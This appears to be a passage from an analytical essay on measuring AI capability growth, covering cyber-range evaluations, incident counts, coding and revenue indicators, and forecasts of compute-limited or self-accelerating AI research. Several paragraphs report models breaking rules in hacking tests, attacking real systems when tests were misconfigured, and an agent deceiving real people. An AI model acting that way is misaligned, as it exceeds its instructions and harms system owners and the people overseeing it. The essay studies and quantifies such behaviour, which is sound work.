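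The results are a limited forecast of real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If Sol had the same starting position, the error made the test easier without favouring the newer models. Zero Energy also cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than Astra, since both succeeded every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper, at a median cost of $168 per success compared with $429 for Astra.

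Models do not generally appear more willing to break rules as they become more capable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor searched hacking tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports similar rates of rule-breaking for three OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences don't indicate a trend. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship with capability across the models it tested and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained them. The monitor misses some cases, so all of these rates are lower bounds.

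### Incidents caused by misconfigured tests

Some incidents in 2026 happened because evaluators connected a test to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found four, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, so Claude attacked real systems while doing what looked like its assigned task. OpenAI had a similar case in tests run by Irregular, where the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address and the model broke into the real site (OpenAI, quoted in Willison 2026).

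These cases differ from AISI's July incident, in which internet access was deliberate and an agent turned to deceiving real people. A misconfigured test can show that a model has the skill to break into a real system, but it is weak evidence that the model would knowingly exceed its instructions. The frequency of such incidents depends mainly on how often evaluators make mistakes, so it can rise even when the model stays the same.

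Anthropic's search also shows that better detection can raise an incident count without any change in the models. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a first scan, which covered 141,006 runs but left out some transcripts, found three incidents. A fourth came to light in August, while staff were collecting material for METR, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Dividing three incidents by the 141,006 runs gives about 2 per 100,000, while dividing four by the number of transcripts in the wider search gives fewer than 1 per 100 million. Neither is the relevant rate, because only runs with an accidental internet connection could have led to an incident.

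### Coding output and revenue

The same conditions apply to indicators unrelated to harm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same programmers, activity would be 2.8 times its old level and releases 1.3 times, so releases per unit of activity would fall by more than half.

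Releases are better evidence of useful output than code changes, because an agent can generate many small changes that nobody ends up using. But releases can understate the AI's capability, because people still decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and these steps can delay a release however fast the code is written. The AI's capability could therefore be higher or lower than the smaller figure suggests.

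Both numbers also describe the effect of using AI rather than improvement in AI itself. A model that never changed could raise total output every year if more programmers adopted it or learned to use it well. To detect an increase in capability, a researcher would need to compare the effects of an older and a newer model on similar programmers doing similar work. The natural measure is output per hour worked, and the researcher would have to count code changes the same way throughout, because agents may divide their work into smaller pieces than people do.

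Revenue has even more possible explanations, because it is the product of the number of customers, how much each one uses and the price. If a company's revenue triples in a year while its average price per token falls by 40%, it is selling five times as many tokens. But if its answers have become five times as long because its models now reason before replying, the number of answers has not grown.

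Customers can also arrive because of advertising, a new sales agreement or a competitor's failure. A company short of chips may have to turn customers away even if its new model is much better. Revenue therefore fails most of the conditions at once, and we can't tell from the total which ones. Customers' choices between two models at the same price are more useful evidence. If customers move their work to the newer model and keep it there after a trial, they probably find it more capable at that work.

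### Why rates seldom identify a cause

An increase in capability can be well measured without our knowing how much of it came from scale and how much from methods. Astra is more capable than Sol, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. OpenAI also says it tried to make Astra better behaved through measures ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the way answers were graded in reinforcement learning. The two models' incident rates reflect all these changes, and a deployed product's rate also depends on its filters and surrounding software.

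A researcher could isolate the effect of scale by running each member of a model family such as LLaMA, whose members differ only in scale, in the same simulation with the same safeguards. Ordinary incident data almost never allow this comparison, because companies have little reason to deploy such a family to comparable customers.

Researchers who can measure success rates on a task would learn far more from them than from incidents. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 runs per model, while distinguishing an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,000. Both are doublings, but the incident comparison needs more runs because nearly all of them contain no event. The incident rate would also reflect both willingness and skill. Converting either rate into a compute-equivalent gain would require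 a curve relating it to training compute.

### A decision procedure

An analyst with a new incident count, output figure or revenue total can work through these steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is about existence, an increase or a cause.
2. For existence, find one well-documented event. Record what the system completed, what help it had and which safeguards were active. A claim of existence needs nothing more.
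3. For an increase, choose an event that requires the capability. If weaker systems cause it as often, or if it depends mainly on willingness, test the capability directly.
4. Find the exposure and a comparison group. Without both, report the count and draw no conclusion about capability.
5. Check whether detection, safeguards, instructions or users changed between the two measurements. If they did, use only the cases they did not affect, or estimate how much of the difference they could explain.
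6. Count independent units, usually runs or customers and not the separate actions of each, and calculate an interval. If it includes no change, the claim of an increase is unproven.
7. For a cause, compare systems that differ only in compute or only in methods. If none exist, leave the cause open and look for model families or retraining experiments instead.

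## Using the split in a forecast

If compute and software both keep growing as they have, a forecaster needs only the total rate of progress. The split matters when either growth rate may change, for example because money or chips run short, or because AI speeds up software research while the stock of chips stays the same.

### If compute growth slows

The simplest forecast uses the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Their slope from the LLaMA families is k = 0.168, and their estimate of software's contribution is 0.297 units a year. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it adds

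$$0.168 \times \ln 4.1 = 0.237$$

The total is 0.53, close to the observed rate. The forecaster can then change the growth of compute and keep software's contribution the same:

| Yearly growth in training compute | From compute | From software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 2× | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 56% of its current pace, and a gain that now takes a year would take 1.8 years. Under the other two LLaMA estimates of k, the pace would be 48% or 70% of the current one.

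These figures assume that recent methods gain no more from scale than the LLaMA models did. If they gain more, part of the 0.30 would stop along with the growth of compute. If k′ is the slope for current methods, the part of software's contribution that would remain is

$$0.297 - (k' - 0.168)\ln 4.1$$

| Slope for current methods | Remaining progress, units a year | Share of the old pace |
|---|---|---|
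| 0.168 | 0.30 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 34% |

Nobody outside the leading companies knows the current slope. Forethought attempts a correction using the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. In those experiments, efficiency doubles about every 7 months when compute grows as it did historically, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. This difference doesn't justify halving the 0.30, because it comes mostly from the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. The LLaMA models are all Transformers, so k already includes that lead. Only methods that steepened the line after LLaMA would lower the 0.30.

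The correction matters more for a legal cap on training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. If the rate were half as fast on a log scale, the equivalent would be only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap would limit capabilities for much longer.

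### If software progress needs compute too

Researchers also use compute to test new methods, so a shortage of chips could slow software progress itself. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast on this idea. In their model, METR's time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A. The efficiency factor improves at the rate

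$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where E is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly as methods advance. Dividing both sides by A shows that A can grow at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at rate

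$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Halving compute growth halves horizon growth, and if compute stopped growing, horizon growth would decline to zero.

This proportionality requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after a correction for models that departed from Chinchilla's ratio. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, which could mean returns to compute are diminishing.

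For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press in 2025, and then extended the growth rate of the last year. On that path, compute growth slows from about 2028. The table gives the delay compared with a continuation of the old trend:

| Time horizon | Reliability | Returns to compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
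| 1 week | 50% | Diminishing | 7 years |
| 1 month | 50% | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| 1 month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves today, a milestone that was two years away is delayed by two years, and one that was four years away is delayed by four.

The delays shrink if horizons grow quickly before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated a doubling time of about seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days in METR's January 2026 revision. If the faster trend continues, AI systems will pass more of the milestones before compute growth slows.

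The assumption that only compute limits research is strong, but including researchers as an input changes the result only modestly. With plausible values for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The same arithmetic implies that ending compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 90%, compared with 44% in the simple calculation on the capability scale. Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about whether software progress can continue without more compute for experiments. In their original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected something in between. They thought that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that companies would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

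### When software progress can sustain itself

The model of Whitfill and colleagues excludes a scenario that worries many forecasters, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates without any new chips. This is often called a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that it is possible because the feedback from better AI researchers could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The balance between the two depends on the returns to research:

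$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1−r). If one doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

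| r | Next doubling | The one after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Progress is steady |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | Progress accelerates |

With r = 2, the times add up to less than 24 months, no matter how many doublings follow. Real progress would hit a limit before then, such as the time a training run takes.

Published estimates of r are close enough to 1 that modest errors matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the estimates' ranges include 1.

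### Measuring efficiency at a fixed budget

Scale-dependent methods can make r look too high, because training runs grew throughout the historical record but would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026) accepts this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and uses invented numbers to try to work out how much it matters.

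Suppose that a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and, with new methods, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company could calculate the efficiency gain in two ways:

| | At the 2026 budget | At the 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

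The 2.5 figure is the right one for a forecast with fixed compute. A company that cannot expand its training runs must use each new method at its current budget, so it never gets the additional benefit that raises the gain to 3.3.

Davidson considers the correction small because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months. Once a new method becomes part of the reference, further growth in its lead over older methods no longer counts as progress. The bias is much larger when the reference is old. In another of his invented examples, mixture-of-experts models save a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the saving grows steadily on a log scale, it is about 1.8 at 10²² FLOP, the budget at which researchers discover the method. An analyst who measures the gain after compute has grown 1,000-fold will record a factor of 4, more than twice the original saving. Measuring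 after threefold growth would overstate the saving by about 13%.

Even a small correction can change the forecast. Replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, since ln 2.5/ln 3.3 is roughly 0.77. An r of 1.4 would fall to about 1.07, still above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall below it, to about 0.92. Davidson's reassurance applies only to companies that update their reference often. Public estimates use records that span a decade, so their bias could be much larger.

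Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to settle the question. The most useful data would be the performance of each year's methods at the previous year's budget and the scaling curve for the older methods. Outsiders cannot produce either for unpublished methods.

### The case for a serious bottleneck

Anson Ho gives scale dependence more weight in an essay for Epoch AI. He argues that existing models of an intelligence explosion attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort, so they may drastically overestimate r. He also thinks software progress is closer to 10-fold a year than the 3-fold that some of these models use. Under the definition above, that change alone would multiply r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Weighing both points, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives a 100,000-fold software gain within a year about a 15%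 chance.

Ho sees several ways around the bottleneck. Automated researchers might find methods that help a great deal at existing budgets, or they might accumulate many small gains that don't depend on scale. Better data could also help, for example if AI systems built better reinforcement learning environments. Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than model recipes makes this more plausible, although their models were very small.

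Scale can also limit the discovery of new methods, which Davidson's correction doesn't address. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical efficiency gain to advances that help little or not at all in small models. If the next such advance looks useless in small experiments, a million automated researchers limited to those experiments might miss it. Davidson had replied to this argument earlier, saying that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs take place at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Experiments of that size are a problem for countries or companies without many chips, but leading companies could keep running them on the chips they have, which weakens the case for a bottleneck at those companies.

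Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past trends less reliable for forecasting in both directions. If larger budgets make new kinds of improvement possible, an explosion that began after another large increase in compute could use methods that no one can find today. A low r measured on small historical models would then be weak evidence about the future.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

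The usual definition of r treats many weak AI researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible and divides AI's contribution to research into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

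An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people hold everything else up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Each part therefore has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{a\,s\,g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

| Input | Baseline | Basis |
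|---|---|---|
| g_E, growth in efficiency | 0.92 a year | Four earlier estimates |
| g_R, growth in research inputs | 0.86 a year | Staff numbers at leading companies |
| g_H, growth in time horizons | 1.93 a year | METR's doubling time of 131 days |
| s, software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | The study by Whitfill and colleagues |
| a, how quickly longer horizons reduce the work left for people | 1.31 | Lengths of METR's tasks |
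| σ, how easily one research task can substitute for another | 0.61 | Economic models of automation |

The growth rates are in natural logarithms. With a = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The factor s is there because part of the growth in horizons came from compute, which is fixed in this scenario.

At these values r_E is 1.07 and r_C is 3.45. The estimate of a depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, but even the lowest value that Tadepalli considers, 0.52, would leave r_C at about 1.4. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. To allow for uncertainty in all six inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges:

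| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The ranking of the uncertainties is more informative. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress showed acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Software's share of horizon growth accounts for only 1% of the uncertainty, because capability returns are usually higher than acceleration requires.

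The baseline for efficiency is itself a compromise between estimates of different things:

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Scale-invariant changes to language models | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

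Tadepalli gives inference efficiency the most weight because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. However, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of models.

The rate of 0.09 is too low for a forecast with fixed compute because it leaves out scale-dependent methods entirely. A company with a fixed budget would still get whatever benefit a new scale-dependent method brings at that budget, and Davidson's 2.5 includes this benefit. Forethought's 13-month doubling time at constant compute corresponds to a rate of about 0.64. Using 0.64 in place of 0.09 would raise the pooled rate to 1.01 and r_E to about 1.17.

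Leaving out experimental compute biases the result towards an explosion. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, whereas the main model of Whitfill and colleagues uses experimental compute as its only research input. If experiments count as a research input alongside staff, inputs have grown by about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. At the baseline rate of efficiency progress, that makes r_E 0.80, and software progress would slow even if AI did the research.
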